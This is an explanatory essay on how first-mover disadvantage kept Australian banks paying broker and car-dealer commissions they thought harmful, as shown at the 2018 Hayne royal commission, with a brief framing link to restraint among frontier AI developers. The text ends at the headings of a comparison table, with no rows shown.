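# Competitive pressure in the 2018 Australian banking royal commission and what it suggests for AI developers

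## The royal commission and how Australian banks sold loans

The Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry was a public inquiry into the conduct of Australia's banks, insurers, retirement funds and financial advisers. The Australian government set it up on 14 December 2017 and appointed a single commissioner, Kenneth Hayne, a former judge of Australia's highest court, the High Court. Hayne delivered an interim report on 28 September 2018. His final report, dated 1 February 2019, contains 76 recommendations, and the government published it on 4 February.

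During the hearings, bankers said they had kept paying certain commissions to the people who sold their loans, even though they thought the commissions harmed borrowers, because a bank that stopped alone would lose business to its rivals. Their explanation raises the question of whether competing firms in any industry can give up a practice they think harmful if no law makes them all do it.

The banking evidence on that question is narrower than people often suggest. It concerns particular payments, most of them lawful at the time, and rests mainly on the banks' own testimony. *Final Report* (Hayne, 2019) put the pursuit of profit by firms and of gain by individuals first among the causes of the misconduct as a whole.

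### Restraint among rivals

Suppose five corner shops near a school all sell children energy drinks that the owners think are bad for them. An owner who stops selling the drinks loses those sales, and probably sales of the crisps and sandwiches bought with them, while the children buy the same drinks next door. A *first-mover disadvantage* is the loss a firm expects if it gives up a profitable practice while its rivals keep it. Its size depends on *competitive pressure*, meaning how much business a firm stands to lose or gain by acting differently from its rivals. If the next shop were an hour's walk away, an owner could stop selling the drinks and lose little business.

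An owner who clears the shelf anyway, without waiting for the other shops or for a law, practises *unilateral restraint*. If the five owners agreed on a rule and checked that each of them followed it, that would be *self-regulation*, meaning rules that an industry or firm writes and polices for itself, without legal force. Or the town council could ban the sale, so no owner would lose customers to another by complying.

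The predicted first-mover disadvantage may not exist. Parents might reward the first shop to stop, but nobody will know until one tries it. An owner who likes the income also has a motive to expect that stopping first would hurt the shop.

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. For such a company, unilateral restraint would mean holding back a model it considers dangerous, or testing it for longer, while its rivals continue.

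### What a royal commission can do

Royal commissions are the highest form of public inquiry in Australia, and governments set them up only in rare cases, according to the Australian Government's *About Royal Commissions*. The Governor-General, who represents the monarch, issues letters patent, a document that appoints the commissioner and lists the matters to investigate, known as the terms of reference.

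A royal commissioner can compel evidence, which a journalist or an ordinary parliamentary critic cannot do. The *Royal Commissions Act 1902* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2023) lets a commissioner summon witnesses, take their evidence on oath and demand documents or written statements. Anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse faces up to two years in prison, and giving false or misleading evidence is a separate offence. The version cited here is a consolidated text slightly later than Hayne's inquiry.

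Royal commissions make findings and recommendations, but they do not decide guilt or impose penalties, as the Rule of Law Education Centre's *Royal Commissions* explains. The Museum of Australian Democracy's *What is a royal commission* adds that they can refer matters to the police. Any prosecution then takes place in the ordinary courts. Commissions also cannot award compensation. The government and parliament decide whether a recommendation becomes law.

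The terms of reference appended to the Financial Services Royal Commission's *Final Report* (2019) required Hayne to inquire into whether financial firms had engaged in misconduct or fallen below community standards, and whether the cause was their culture, governance or other practices, such as how they paid people. He also had to consider whether the law, the regulators and the industry's self-regulation were adequate. The terms mention competition only once, as one of the things he had to bear in mind before proposing new laws. Nobody asked the commission to measure how far competition had driven bad conduct, and it learned what it did about this while looking into pay.

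The royal commission held seven rounds of public hearings. The first six each covered one subject: consumer lending in March 2018, financial advice in April, small and medium businesses in May, regional and remote communities from late June, superannuation (Australia's compulsory retirement saving) in August, and insurance in September. The Financial Services Royal Commission's *Interim Report* (2018) dealt with the first four. In the seventh round, in the last two weeks of November, Hayne put policy questions to chief executives, board chairs and the heads of the regulators. Much of the evidence on rivalry and broker pay comes from that round, when executives explained their past decisions under oath and the exhibits included internal bank emails and slides.

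The commission also received 10,323 submissions about past conduct, 61 per cent of them about banking. Of the people who had already complained about their treatment, 87 per cent were unhappy with the result. Hayne could not examine every case in public, so he picked some that seemed "reasonably illustrative" of the complaints. This was a sensible way to learn what kinds of things went wrong, but it doesn't show how common each kind was, because people chose whether to complain and the commission then chose which of their cases to examine.

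### The banks, the regulators and the fight over an inquiry

Four banks dominate the Australian market: Commonwealth Bank, Westpac, National Australia Bank (NAB) and ANZ. When Prime Minister Turnbull announced the inquiry, Treasurer Scott Morrison said the major banks made up more than a third of the value of the Australian share market and had some 17.6 million customers (Turnbull, 2017, *Press Conference with the Hon. Scott Morrison MP, Treasurer*). The country had about 25 million people.

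Two regulators supervise Australian banks. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates how financial firms treat their customers. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) oversees their soundness, which is roughly whether a bank has the capital and controls to survive losses and keep its promises to depositors. A bank can meet all of APRA's requirements and still sell people bigger loans than they need.

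The press had been reporting scandals at the banks since at least 2014, and opposition politicians had been calling for a royal commission for some time. The banks replied that they already faced enough scrutiny. By the end of 2017 they were the subject of 15 official or semi-official inquiries, according to Sydney Business Insights, a University of Sydney programme. In ANZ's *Joint CEOs and Chairs letter* (2017), the leaders of all four banks repeated their view that further inquiries were "costly and unnecessary distractions".

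The government had its own reasons for opposing a royal commission. Turnbull argued that it would have stalled reforms already under way, because everyone in the industry would have asked to wait for its findings. Morrison, the Treasurer, thought it would raise false hopes of compensation among people the banks had hurt. In Treasury's *Interview with Ben Davis, 4BC* (2017), he also said that such an inquiry posed "real risks" to the financial system.

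They gave in for political reasons. *Australia to Investigate Financial Industry*, from Fox Business, reported that some members of the governing coalition were threatening to force a parliamentary vote. Two pending by-elections had also left the government short of votes in the House of Representatives. If parliament set up an inquiry against the government's wishes, ministers would lose control of its terms. On 30 November 2017 the four banks published their letter, which, despite its objections, asked the government to act and end the uncertainty. The cabinet agreed to a royal commission the same morning, and Turnbull called the step "regrettable but necessary". The bankers who testified a year later had spent years trying to avoid such hearings, which is a reason for caution where their evidence excuses them.

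### How a mortgage broker gets paid

A mortgage broker connects people who want a home loan with lenders. The broker asks about the borrower's income and spending, suggests a loan, submits the application and, where possible, negotiates the terms. Most brokers reach lenders through an aggregator, a firm that holds the contracts with the lenders and keeps part of the commission.

By 2017 brokers were the main way Australians got a mortgage, settling 55.7 per cent of all home loans in the September quarter, according to The Adviser's *Royal commission releases mortgage broking report*. Hayne records that about 40 per cent of Commonwealth Bank's loans and about 55 per cent of ANZ's came through brokers. Smaller lenders with few branches generally relied on them more.

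The borrower typically pays the broker nothing, and the lender pays two commissions. The *upfront commission* is a percentage of the loan amount, paid when the lender makes the loan. The *trail commission* is a much smaller percentage of the balance still owing, paid every year for as long as the loan lasts. *Brokers In The Firing Line* (Zahos, 2017), citing the investment bank UBS, put the average upfront commission on a $500,000 loan at about $2,700 and the average trail at 0.14 per cent, which is $700 in the first year and shrinks as the borrower pays the loan down (all sums here are in Australian dollars). At those rates, the total trail equals the upfront commission after about four years.

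If the same borrower takes $550,000 instead, the broker earns another $270 upfront and $70 more in the first year. If the borrower takes $100,000, the upfront payment is only about $550 on ANZ's figures, for what may be much the same paperwork. These sums are modest on a single loan, but across the industry lenders paid about $1.4 billion in upfront commissions and $984 million in trail in 2015, according to the ASIC figures in Banking Day's *Risks galore in ASIC broker commissions review*. Upfront commissions had nearly doubled from $729 million three years earlier. The 2015 upfront total was 0.8 per cent of the money lent, well above the UBS rate, though the UBS figure leaves out the aggregator's cut.

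ASIC had collected those numbers at the government's request for its *Review of mortgage broker remuneration* (2017). Its staff saw a clear conflict of interest in the standard arrangement. Money Management's *Why mortgage brokers should be worried* includes ASIC's warning that a broker could recommend a larger loan than the customer needs or can afford, or steer the customer to an interest-only loan to make the amount larger. The borrower repays no principal for a time on an interest-only loan, so the broker's trail commission does not shrink during that period.

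Commissions can also influence the choice of lender. A broker decides which lenders to show a borrower, so a bank pays commission partly to be recommended. Hayne thought that banks valued the trail commission for this reason, because it tied brokers to lenders. He wrote that it was "money for nothing" to brokers, since their work ended when the loan began and he had no evidence of continuing service. Defenders of the trail said that it kept brokers in touch with their customers and removed the temptation to move them from loan to loan for new upfront commissions. Hayne thought that a clawback, under which the broker repays the commission if the loan ends early, dealt with that temptation better. His answer is persuasive on switching, at least, because a clawback can penalise it directly without the expense of paying brokers for decades.

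Few borrowers had much reason to notice any of this. Brokers did not bill them, and even borrowers who learned the amount of the commission did not pay it directly. Borrowers told ASIC they used brokers mainly for access to a wider range of loans, a better deal and the broker's expertise. The brokers' trade association advertised the same benefits. Even the banks' contracts stated that the broker acted for the borrower and not for the lender. Yet no statute required brokers to act in the borrower's best interests, although the law required this of financial advisers.

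### Misconduct, community standards and the law

The terms of reference distinguished *misconduct* from *conduct below community standards and expectations*, and broker commissions fell mostly into the second, milder category. Misconduct covered criminal offences, misleading or deceptive conduct, breaches of trust or duty, and breaches of a professional standard or widely adopted benchmark, so it was a little wider than law-breaking. The letters patent left the second category undefined. A broker who falsifies a customer's income on an application commits misconduct, while a bank that pays the broker more for a bigger loan may break no rule but still do something that most customers would object to if they understood it.

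Parliament had already banned most *conflicted remuneration* for financial advisers in 2012, meaning pay that could reasonably be expected to influence what an adviser recommends. The ban did not cover mortgage brokers because an ordinary home loan did not count as a "financial product" under the relevant part of the Corporations Act. Hayne nevertheless considered commissions tied to loan size to be conflicted remuneration, and recommended that the law end them.

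There was some doubt about whether the commissions were legal. Holders of a credit licence had to have adequate arrangements to ensure that conflicts of interest did not disadvantage their clients. In the interim report, Hayne suggested that lenders who paid such commissions might be in breach of that duty, as The Adviser reported in *Commissions ‘might’ breach NCCP*. But no statute prohibited the commissions outright, and banks were not legally required to pay them. Each bank could at any time have offered brokers a *flat fee*, which does not rise with the size of the loan.

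## Why Commonwealth Bank kept paying commissions it believed harmed borrowers

Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest home lender, came within about a week of announcing a flat fee in April 2017. Matt Comyn, who then ran its retail bank, had settled on an amount, a starting date and a payment to ease the change for good brokers. He dropped the plan because he expected no other bank to follow. Comyn was chief executive by 19 November 2018, when the royal commission questioned him about it. Rowena Orr, the barrister leading the questioning, had his emails from the period. The emails predate the inquiry, so the worry about rivals found throughout them can't be an excuse the bank invented for Hayne.

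### The evidence against broker loans

In October and November 2016 the bank reviewed five years of home loans to see how borrowers who had used brokers were faring. Orr later cited the bank's paper on the results at a hearing, according to Mitchell's *CBA boss wanted FOFA-style reforms for mortgage industry* (2018). Loans from brokers were "reliably associated with higher leverage", meaning that their borrowers carried more debt for their means. These loans were also more often interest-only and cost more in interest than loans the bank had sold directly. The study also found that brokers sent more loans to lenders that paid higher commissions, according to The Guardian's live report of Comyn's evidence, *CBA chief agrees executive's scathing note an 'indictment' on bank* (2018).

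The bank gave the study to ASIC, which published its own review of broker pay in March 2017. ASIC's figures, from several lenders, support a narrower claim. In 2015 the average broker loan was 7.4 per cent larger than the average direct loan. But brokers' customers were also about two years younger and earned some $6,000 less, so brokers might not have caused the whole difference. After adjusting for such factors, ASIC still found that broker loans were larger, and that their ratios of loan to property value were typically 1 to 4 per cent higher. The gap in interest-only loans was much wider. Brokers arranged at least 50 per cent more of them at each of the eight lenders reviewed, and up to four times as many at one lender.

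Other differences were small or absent. Brokers did not get their customers consistently better or worse interest rates. At some lenders, the adjustment removed the difference in late payments. At the lender with the widest gap, a broker loan was 25 per cent more likely to fall 30 days behind on payments. If 1 per cent of direct loans ran late, 1.25 per cent of broker loans did. Broker customers also made fewer extra repayments at most lenders. ASIC did not treat a bigger loan as a bad result in itself, because that depended on what the borrower needed and could afford.

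Hayne put the findings more strongly. He credited ASIC with showing that broker loans had higher leverage "even for customers with an identical estimate of risk", and that the borrowers paid their loans down more slowly and were more likely to fall behind. The two paragraphs he cites from ASIC's review cover only the size of the loans and the ratio of loan to property value. Much of his wording matches the bank's own paper, which is a month older. He said that ASIC's findings appeared to rest on the bank's work, but he also treated them as confirming it. Some of the findings he credited to ASIC therefore probably came from the bank's account of its own study rather than from an independent check by the regulator.

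The Mortgage and Finance Association of Australia, the brokers' trade body, attributed the gap to people with complicated finances tending to go to a broker, and complained that the commission had overlooked this. This is a fair objection to raw comparisons, and it may still hold after ASIC's adjustments, which could account only for what the lenders recorded. But the difference between borrowers would have to be large to produce four times as many interest-only loans. Hayne thought that any causes other than the way lenders paid brokers were "less obvious". His conclusion seems reasonable for interest-only loans and weaker for late payments.

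The bank's managers believed the commissions harmed borrowers, whatever the true size of the harm. On 10 February 2017 Ian Narev, then chief executive, wrote to Stephen Sedgwick, whom the banks' trade association had asked to review pay in retail banking. In the letter, which Mitchell quotes, Narev agreed that commissions linked to loan size "can potentially lead to poor customer outcomes". He supported ending that link "across the industry" and was open to extending the rules for financial advisers to mortgages.

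### Two kinds of flat fee

In late 2016 Comyn had first proposed a more radical change to Narev and the executive committee, under which borrowers would pay the broker themselves, as they had in the Netherlands since 2013. MPA's *CBA CEO's bombshell royal commission testimony reveals he pushed for flat-fee model*, a report in the brokers' trade press, gives the fullest account of his emails, in which he wrote that the bank was "contemplating publicly advocating" such a system. He flew to Britain to meet the Dutch regulator who had overseen the change. He concluded that Dutch brokers had resisted the change and later won back their share of the market.

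A single bank would struggle to introduce that model. If Commonwealth Bank alone made borrowers pay a broker $2,000, they could choose another lender and get the broker's help for free. According to The Guardian, Comyn wrote to Narev that it was "very hard for us to move unilaterally so we would need legislation". Comyn also saw a problem if the whole industry switched, because a large bank could waive the charge for people who came to its branches, making brokers look expensive. Dutch law dealt with this by making lenders charge their direct customers for advice too.

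ANZ objected instead that small borrowers would lose. It calculated that a flat fee of $2,302, paid by the borrower, would exceed the upfront commission ANZ then paid brokers on any loan below about $419,000. Hayne answered that brokers were already arranging small loans for far less than $2,302, so the market need not settle on one fee for everyone.

By February 2017 Commonwealth Bank was considering a milder version, in which the lender would still pay the broker, but the same amount for a loan of any size. According to MPA, the bank hoped this would spare small broking firms a damaging loss of income. This change needed no new law. The paper attached to Narev's letter, quoted in Banking Day's *CBA admits broker commissions lead to larger, riskier loans*, said that a flat fee would make brokers "agnostic towards loan size and leverage". Because brokers might split one loan into several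 to collect more fees, the bank suggested tying the payment to the property.

Comyn nearly announced this milder fee, but he told the commission he would like to see the borrower-paid fee, which he called "the most attractive model", The Adviser reported. Some accounts of the hearing confuse the two, which makes it seem that the bank almost did something far more drastic.

A flat fee from the lender would also have fixed less. It would have removed the broker's reason to enlarge a loan. But a broker paid only when the lender approves a loan would still have had a reason to get it approved, and perhaps to ask few questions about the borrower's spending. Brokers could also still have favoured whichever lender paid most. Hayne thought the borrowers' results were consistent with two causes, the link between pay and loan size and the fact that lenders paid brokers at all, and a flat fee would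 have removed only the first.

### April 2017

Comyn at first intended to go ahead only with support. He hoped ASIC's review would recommend a flat fee, and told Narev that the regulator knew the bank would back one. He thought other lenders would follow regulatory guidance even if it had no legal force.

Narev replied with a warning that banks, even big ones, had often taken on the brokers and lost, and that "the prisoner's dilemma still applies here". In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all of them cooperated, but each does better by refusing to, whatever the others do. NAB and ANZ relied heavily on brokers, Narev wrote, and if they were smart they could treat Commonwealth Bank's move as a chance to win brokers over. If Comyn meant to move first, "you had better be sure". MPA places this exchange before the release of ASIC's review, so the bank's two most senior people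 on the matter were discussing the disadvantage of moving first more than eight months before the government announced a royal commission.

The review came out on 16 March without the recommendation Comyn wanted. ASIC proposed that the industry drop its bonus commissions and the free trips and hospitality that lenders gave brokers. It also proposed changing the standard commission to weaken the reward for oversized loans. It said another review in three or four years should consider whether anything more fundamental was necessary.

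Comyn decided to try anyway, and on 12 April he emailed Narev a proposal to replace commissions with a flat fee, provided that the broker's customers were doing well. He called it "an opportunity that will not be repeated" and noted that house prices had pushed broker commissions up by 45 per cent since 2009. The bank would make a transition payment to its better existing brokers to protect them "in case other lenders do not follow".

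Brokers would have minded the change because the cut was large. The bank expected a broker's earnings on an average loan to fall by 65 per cent, from $6,627 under the existing system to $2,310 under the new one. It chose the lower figure to match the going price of complex financial advice. Hayne found the gap between what brokers and advisers earned striking. Advisers had to set out their advice in a formal written statement and brokers did not, and he considered home loans fairly simple products. The $6,627 almost certainly included several years of trail as well as the upfront commission, because at the rates the bank assumed, 0.6 to 0.7 per cent of the loan, an upfront payment of that size would require a loan of about a million dollars.

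Press reports disagree about the timing. The Adviser's *Mortgage Choice, AFG call out CBA 'bullying'* reports that the bank sought to bring in the fee in January 2018, while Pike, in *Major CEO backs fee for service*, dates the discussions to April 2017. The email, as quoted by The Guardian, resolves the disagreement: "We are proposing to announce next week, effective in February 2018." The bank therefore planned to announce the fee in the week after 12 April 2017 and introduce it about ten months later.

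The announcement never came. When Orr asked what had happened, Comyn said the bank had come to believe that "nobody will follow". It would lose a material amount of business, he said, and its customers would be no better off. He said he had meant to go through with the plan when he sent the email, and he did not mention anything the bank had learned about its rivals since then.

Hayne accepted this account. He found that Comyn had been "on the edge of announcing" the fee but decided against it because he believed other lenders would not move unless a regulator forced them to, so the bank would lose business from brokers for no real benefit to consumers. Hayne did not decide whether the other banks would have held out. The emails show that the plan was serious and that the bank feared moving first, but the only evidence Hayne cites that this fear finally stopped the plan is a single page of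 Comyn's testimony.

### Competing for brokers

The commission had first heard the argument eight months before Comyn appeared. On 15 March 2018 Daniel Huggins, the executive in charge of Commonwealth Bank's home lending, agreed that the commission structure contained a conflict of interest. Orr read him Narev's letter to Sedgwick and asked whether it stated the bank's position. Huggins hesitated, then said it did, but the bank would need to consider how to implement it. Thirteen months after the letter, the bank still paid brokers by volume and tied their commissions to loan size.

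Banking Day reports two reasons Huggins gave for this. He said there was "a first mover problem", because whoever went first would probably "lose a lot of volume". He also said that if only half the lenders changed, there would be a new conflict. A broker choosing between a flat fee from one bank and a larger commission from another would have an extra reason to recommend the second bank.

Few people accept the risk of losing customers to rivals as a reason to go on doing harm, and a firm that treats its customers better can usually expect some of them to notice and come back. But Huggins feared losing brokers, who knew exactly what each bank paid, while most borrowers did not. A bank that cut its commissions would annoy brokers and get little thanks from borrowers. ASIC had made a similar complaint, that lenders were competing by offering more to the people who distributed their loans when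 they should have been competing mainly through better loans and service.

ASIC's figures suggest the fear of losing business was well founded. The average broker group had access to 29 lenders, but an individual broking business sent 80 per cent of its lending, by value, to just four. A bank that dropped out of a broker's top four could lose most of that broker's business at once. When one lender raised its commission for a limited period, the volume of loans it sold rose more than fourfold. Brokers may have hurried some loans through to catch the offer, and cutting commission might not reduce volumes as sharply as raising it increased them. Still, the cut Commonwealth Bank was considering was much larger than the usual differences between lenders. Upfront rates commonly differed by 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the loan, or $500 to $1,500 on a loan of $500,000, while Commonwealth Bank was thinking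 of paying over $4,000 less per loan, although that sum includes trail commission.

Hayne does not estimate how much business the bank would have lost from the change, but Comyn's claim that borrowers would not have benefited depends on the size of that loss. Borrowers whose brokers kept sending loans to Commonwealth Bank would have gained, because their brokers would have had no reason to talk them into a bigger loan. If the bank had lost only a little business, the change would have helped many of its customers. Comyn's claim therefore makes sense only if he expected the bank to lose nearly all its broker loans.

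Some evidence on whether rivals would have followed exists, but all of it is from later. Westpac, NAB and a group of regional banks were still resisting changes to broker pay in their submissions on Hayne's September 2018 interim report, which supports Comyn's guess. But Shayne Elliott, the head of ANZ, told the commission that November that a lender-paid flat fee was a "credible alternative" to commissions, according to Digital Finance Analytics' *ANZ CEO weighs in on the HEM debate*. By then the banks had spent most of a year under public attack, and Elliott was speaking to a commissioner who had already criticised the commissions. His testimony is therefore weak evidence of what ANZ would have done in April 2017, when taking Commonwealth Bank's brokers would have been an easy way to grow.

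ASIC also made this argument in a submission to the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. It said that first-mover disadvantage and the difficulty of acting together could stop firms from dropping practices they knew to be harmful, and that a regulator would then have to step in. Yet ASIC was slow to apply this to brokers. Comyn had been waiting for ASIC to recommend a flat fee, but late in 2018 ASIC was still telling Hayne that it was "too early to determine" whether the industry's voluntary changes went far enough.

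After dropping its own plan, Commonwealth Bank took part in the Combined Industry Forum, a group of lenders and broker bodies that agreed in December 2017 to end volume bonuses and to base commissions on the amount a borrower drew down. By July 2018 the forum reported that the volume bonuses had ended. The lenders could evidently act together on these changes, but they kept the upfront and trail commissions, which Hayne saw as the source of the harm.

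### The brokers' accusation

Brokers saw Comyn's evidence as an attack by a competitor. The Adviser reported that the heads of Mortgage Choice and AFG, two large broker groups, called his support for reform a "thinly veiled" attempt to draw attention away from the bank's own misconduct. Connective (2018), another broker group, objected to how much of the hearing dealt with broker pay and asked, "Do we really have a problem to fix?"

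They had grounds for suspicion. Commonwealth Bank also sold loans through its own branches, and Huggins had told the royal commission that those loans carried a higher margin, though some of the saved broker commission went on running the branches. Brokers had brought in 41 per cent of the bank's existing home loans but only about 36 per cent of its new ones in the second half of 2017. Huggins said he wanted to keep broker sales level and expand the bank's own. MPA reports that Comyn conceded the bank "could gain from any interruption in the mortgage broker model", and that in an April 2017 email he put the cumulative saving at $197 million if the rest of the market moved too.

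The bank was also less strict about its own staff. Comyn accepted that bonuses carry an inherent risk that employees will put themselves ahead of customers, but he had kept them for home lending. He said that when British banks cut such bonuses, more borrowers went to brokers and the banks closed branches. This was again an argument about losing business to competitors, in this case brokers. ASIC had seen bonuses of over $300,000 for some staff at the major banks, and some worth more than twice the person's salary.

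Commonwealth Bank's ownership of broker businesses counts against the brokers' reading. The bank controlled Aussie Home Loans, a large broker group, and owned a minority stake in Mortgage Choice. It received 37.3 per cent of the lending that Aussie's brokers arranged, compared with 20.9 per cent of the market overall. A cut in broker pay would have hurt businesses that brought the bank both income and customers. The bank was selling Aussie by the time of the final report.

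Hayne's response to the accusation was that bankers might well be serving the interests of banks, but the same suspicion applied "with no less force" to brokers, so he would judge the arguments on their merits. That is fair when assessing the harm to borrowers, because ASIC's figures on interest-only loans don't depend on anyone's motives, but it helps less in judging why the bank behaved as it did. Commonwealth Bank stood to save $197 million if every lender cut commissions, and to lose loans if it cut them alone, so it would have wanted a rule for the whole industry whether or not it cared about borrowers. Self-interest and first-mover disadvantage predict the same behaviour here, and the emails contain signs of both.

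The bank could also have argued for such a rule in public without changing the commissions it paid. Brokers might have punished a lender for campaigning against their pay, and Hayne found it unsurprising that lenders did not want to be seen breaking ranks. But arguing publicly would surely have harmed the bank less than being the only lender to cut the fee, and Comyn had considered it in 2016. Narev instead made the case to Sedgwick in a confidential submission, which Orr read from at a public hearing 13 months later.

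## Westpac's car-dealer commissions, and the cases where a bank did move first

Westpac gave the royal commission much the same reason as Commonwealth Bank for continuing to pay a commission it considered unfair. The payment was a *flex commission*, which a lender pays a car dealer for arranging a loan and which rises with the interest rate the dealer gets the buyer to accept. Mortgage brokers earned more when customers borrowed more, but a car dealer could earn more on a loan of the same size by charging a higher rate. Yet in the same period Westpac gave up another kind of commission before the other big banks did, and ANZ stopped paying flex commissions almost a year before it had to.

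### How dealers and lenders split the interest

The lender gave the dealer a base rate, and the dealer chose how much to add to it. ASIC's *Flex commission arrangements in the car finance market* (2017), which set out the regulator's case for a ban, includes a loan of about $45,300 with a base rate of 7.99 per cent. At that rate the buyer would have paid $9,818 in interest and the dealer would have received $453 in commission. The buyer agreed to 12.74 per cent instead, which raised the interest to $16,214 and the commission to $3,332. Of the extra $6,396 in interest, the dealer got $2,879 and the lender kept $3,517. The figures fit a five-year loan, so the buyer paid about $107 a month more than at the base rate.

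Under some agreements the dealer took as much as 80 per cent of the interest above the base rate. Dealers could often add seven percentage points or more to that rate, and the amount did not depend on the risk that the buyer would default, so a reliable borrower who didn't haggle could pay more than an unreliable one who did. ASIC examined about 25,500 loans that seven lenders made in May 2013. The average rate was 3.6 points above the base rate. About 15 per cent of the buyers, or 3,800 people, paid at least seven points above the base rate, and only one buyer in eight paid the base rate or less.

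The gap between the two rates probably overstates the harm, because lenders treated the base rate as a wholesale price and would not have offered it to everyone. ASIC also compared the dealer's rate with what an independent lender might charge. On a $25,000 loan over five years, a buyer paying 16 per cent lost $6,062 against a base rate of 8 per cent, but only about $2,350 against an independent lender's 13 per cent. (ASIC printed $1,575 for the second sum, but its own repayment figures give the higher one.)

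### Westpac's reasons for continuing

Phillip Godkin, who ran Westpac's specialist finance business, testified on 21 March 2018. When Hayne asked why the bank still paid flex commissions, Godkin answered that it would be "impossible to stop unilaterally without stepping away from the market altogether", according to The New Daily's *Royal commission* (2018). An internal Westpac review had already found a "significant risk of unfair consumer outcomes". Godkin also said dealers would resist because many of them would lose money without their income from finance and insurance.

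Godkin said Westpac was typically first or second in car finance through dealers, with billions of dollars on loan, according to Banking Day's *Car dealers' profit share too good to stop*. A lender that large might have been able to change how the market worked, but it also had more dealer business to lose than most lenders.

If Westpac had paid dealers a fixed commission equal to their average earnings from flex, it would have ended up paying that amount for the least profitable customers. Suppose it had offered $1,900 on the loan described above. When a buyer bargained the rate down to the base, a rival would have paid the dealer $453, so the dealer would have preferred Westpac. When a buyer accepted 12.74 per cent, the rival would have paid $3,332 and won the loan. Westpac did have some hold over dealers, since car lenders also financed dealers' stock and supplied them with software and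 training, but a dealer could use more than one lender.

Hayne accepted Westpac's explanation, citing the bank's submission that stopping "would simply leave the market to others who did not". He called flex commissions one of the "starker examples" of a change that important firms wanted but that had failed because of first-mover disadvantage, and he thought regulation had been necessary.

ASIC's consultations in December 2015 and May 2016 provide better support, because they took place well before anyone had to justify their conduct to Hayne. Some lenders told ASIC they would rather set rates according to risk but expected to lose business to competitors if they changed alone. ASIC also predicted that if it took a single lender to court and won, dealers would send their loans to lenders that still paid flex commissions. No lender said it was worried that a ban would reduce its revenue.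 This is consistent with lenders being at risk only if they stopped alone, although ASIC also expected them to recover much of the lost interest by charging other customers more. The lenders that replied individually were divided between a ban, a limit of three points above the base rate, and no new rule.

Westpac's chief executive, Brian Hartzer, presented the bank as a supporter of reform. In *SPEECH* (2018), an address to a banking conference that April, he said Westpac had "advocated for the removal of flex-commissions" and had introduced its own cap in the meantime. He also wanted a "level playing field" covering car dealers, mortgage brokers and lenders other than banks. If Westpac did argue for a ban before ASIC announced one, it went further than Commonwealth Bank, which made its case on broker pay in confidence. But Hartzer spoke seven months after ASIC made the ban, when Westpac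 had little to lose by supporting it.

The cap is weak evidence that Westpac was willing to act alone. The law firm Maurice Blackburn's *Amended Writ* (2024), a claim for borrowers who later sued Westpac, dates the cap to August 2016, three months after ASIC began asking lenders about a possible limit. Hayne recorded that other lenders had also begun to set maximum rates. Still, the cap reduced the worst overcharging without driving Westpac out of the market.

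Hartzer argued in the same speech that banks had no long-run reason to exploit customers, because about 80 per cent of the value of a Westpac share came from profits more than three years away. By that reasoning, Westpac should have been willing to lose some dealer business for a while. But his argument holds only if customers notice how a bank treats them, and car buyers had little chance to notice. Most dealers had no legal duty to disclose their commissions, and buyers generally assumed that the lender had set the rate.

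Hartzer testified on 21 November, three weeks after the ban took effect. Michael Hodge, a barrister assisting the commission, asked him about a car loan that Westpac should not have approved. Hartzer denied that the pay of the bank's own staff had contributed. According to The Adviser's *Westpac refutes remuneration drove car loan misconduct*, he suggested that the dealer might have been pursuing a commission or trying to help the customer get a car. Hodge asked which was more likely, that the dealer was seeking profit or that the dealer had misled the bank "out of the goodness of the dealer's heart".

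### The ban, and ANZ's early stop

ASIC first planned to act against lenders one at a time by attaching conditions to their licences. The industry wanted any change to apply to everyone at once, so ASIC switched to a rule for the whole market. It announced the ban in March 2017 and made it law that September, but it took effect only on 1 November 2018. Lenders could still pay dealers other kinds of commission.

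The industry had asked for about 18 months to renegotiate its contracts, partly because lenders that changed early might lose business. ASIC accepted that borrowers would still be overcharged in the meantime, and said it would encourage lenders to reduce the harm voluntarily. If lending had continued as in May 2013, more than 50,000 people would have paid interest at least seven percentage points above the base rate between September 2017 and November 2018. The actual number was probably smaller because of the new caps.

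When Godkin said it was impossible to stop alone, every competitor was already required to stop within about seven months. Westpac might still have lost some dealers permanently by stopping first, but it could no longer expect the disadvantage to last indefinitely.

ANZ stopped paying flex commissions about eleven months before the deadline and went on making car loans. The New Daily's *ANZ charged car buyers interest as high as 24 per cent* reports that Guy Mendelson, the bank's head of personal finance, told the commission it had paid them until December 2017. Dealers had been able to add up to eight percentage points to a base rate of between 6 and 16 per cent. ANZ replaced this system with published rates, which dealers could lower but not raise.

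In March 2018 ANZ decided to suspend the whole $2.5 billion business from the end of April. This decision was separate from ending its flex commissions, and Mendelson gave different reasons for it. He said the lending system dated from Esanda, ANZ's former car finance company, and that the bank had been slow to integrate it and had not set aside enough capital that year to upgrade it. If dealers did leave, ANZ's experience would support Godkin's prediction, but Mendelson's explanation, as The New Daily reports it, does not mention dealers leaving.

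ANZ therefore shows that a bank could stop before the deadline and remain in the market for at least a few months. It had less to lose than Westpac because it had sold its car loan book to Macquarie in October 2015 (*O'Brien v ANZ & Anor*, Supreme Court of Victoria, 2025). It also knew that its competitors would soon have to follow, so its decision was more early compliance with a ban than unilateral restraint.

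### Two changes Westpac made early

Westpac was the first major bank to announce an end to the *grandfathered commissions* that its own advisers received. These were older commissions on investments and other financial products, which had stayed legal when Parliament banned most new ones in 2012. Banking Day's *Westpac gets off lightly* reports that the change affected about 140,000 client accounts and cost Westpac $40.8 million a year in revenue. Hayne praised Westpac for the change.

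No law yet required the bank to do this, although the royal commission had held hearings on financial advice in April 2018 and a legal ban came later. At the November hearing, Hodge asked why Westpac had not acted sooner, since the 2012 reforms must have made it clear that commissions did not serve clients. Hartzer replied that a commission was not necessarily against a customer's interest, but that the way the old ones worked had created a risk that advisers would put their own interests first. Westpac moved before its main rivals, but about six years after Parliament banned new commissions of the same kind.

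Westpac was also early to ask home loan applicants about more categories of spending. Lenders had relied too heavily on a standard estimate of household expenses, which could make a family with costly commitments seem able to afford a larger loan than it could. Westpac made the change even though closer checks slow down an application and can reduce the amount a bank will lend, so a broker might prefer a lender that asks fewer questions. But the law already required lenders to check a borrower's finances, so Westpac was partly meeting an existing duty more fully.

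### Comparing the decisions

The table sets these cases beside Commonwealth Bank's abandoned flat fee for mortgage brokers.

| Decision | Who could take business elsewhere | Business or revenue at stake | Ban or legal duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
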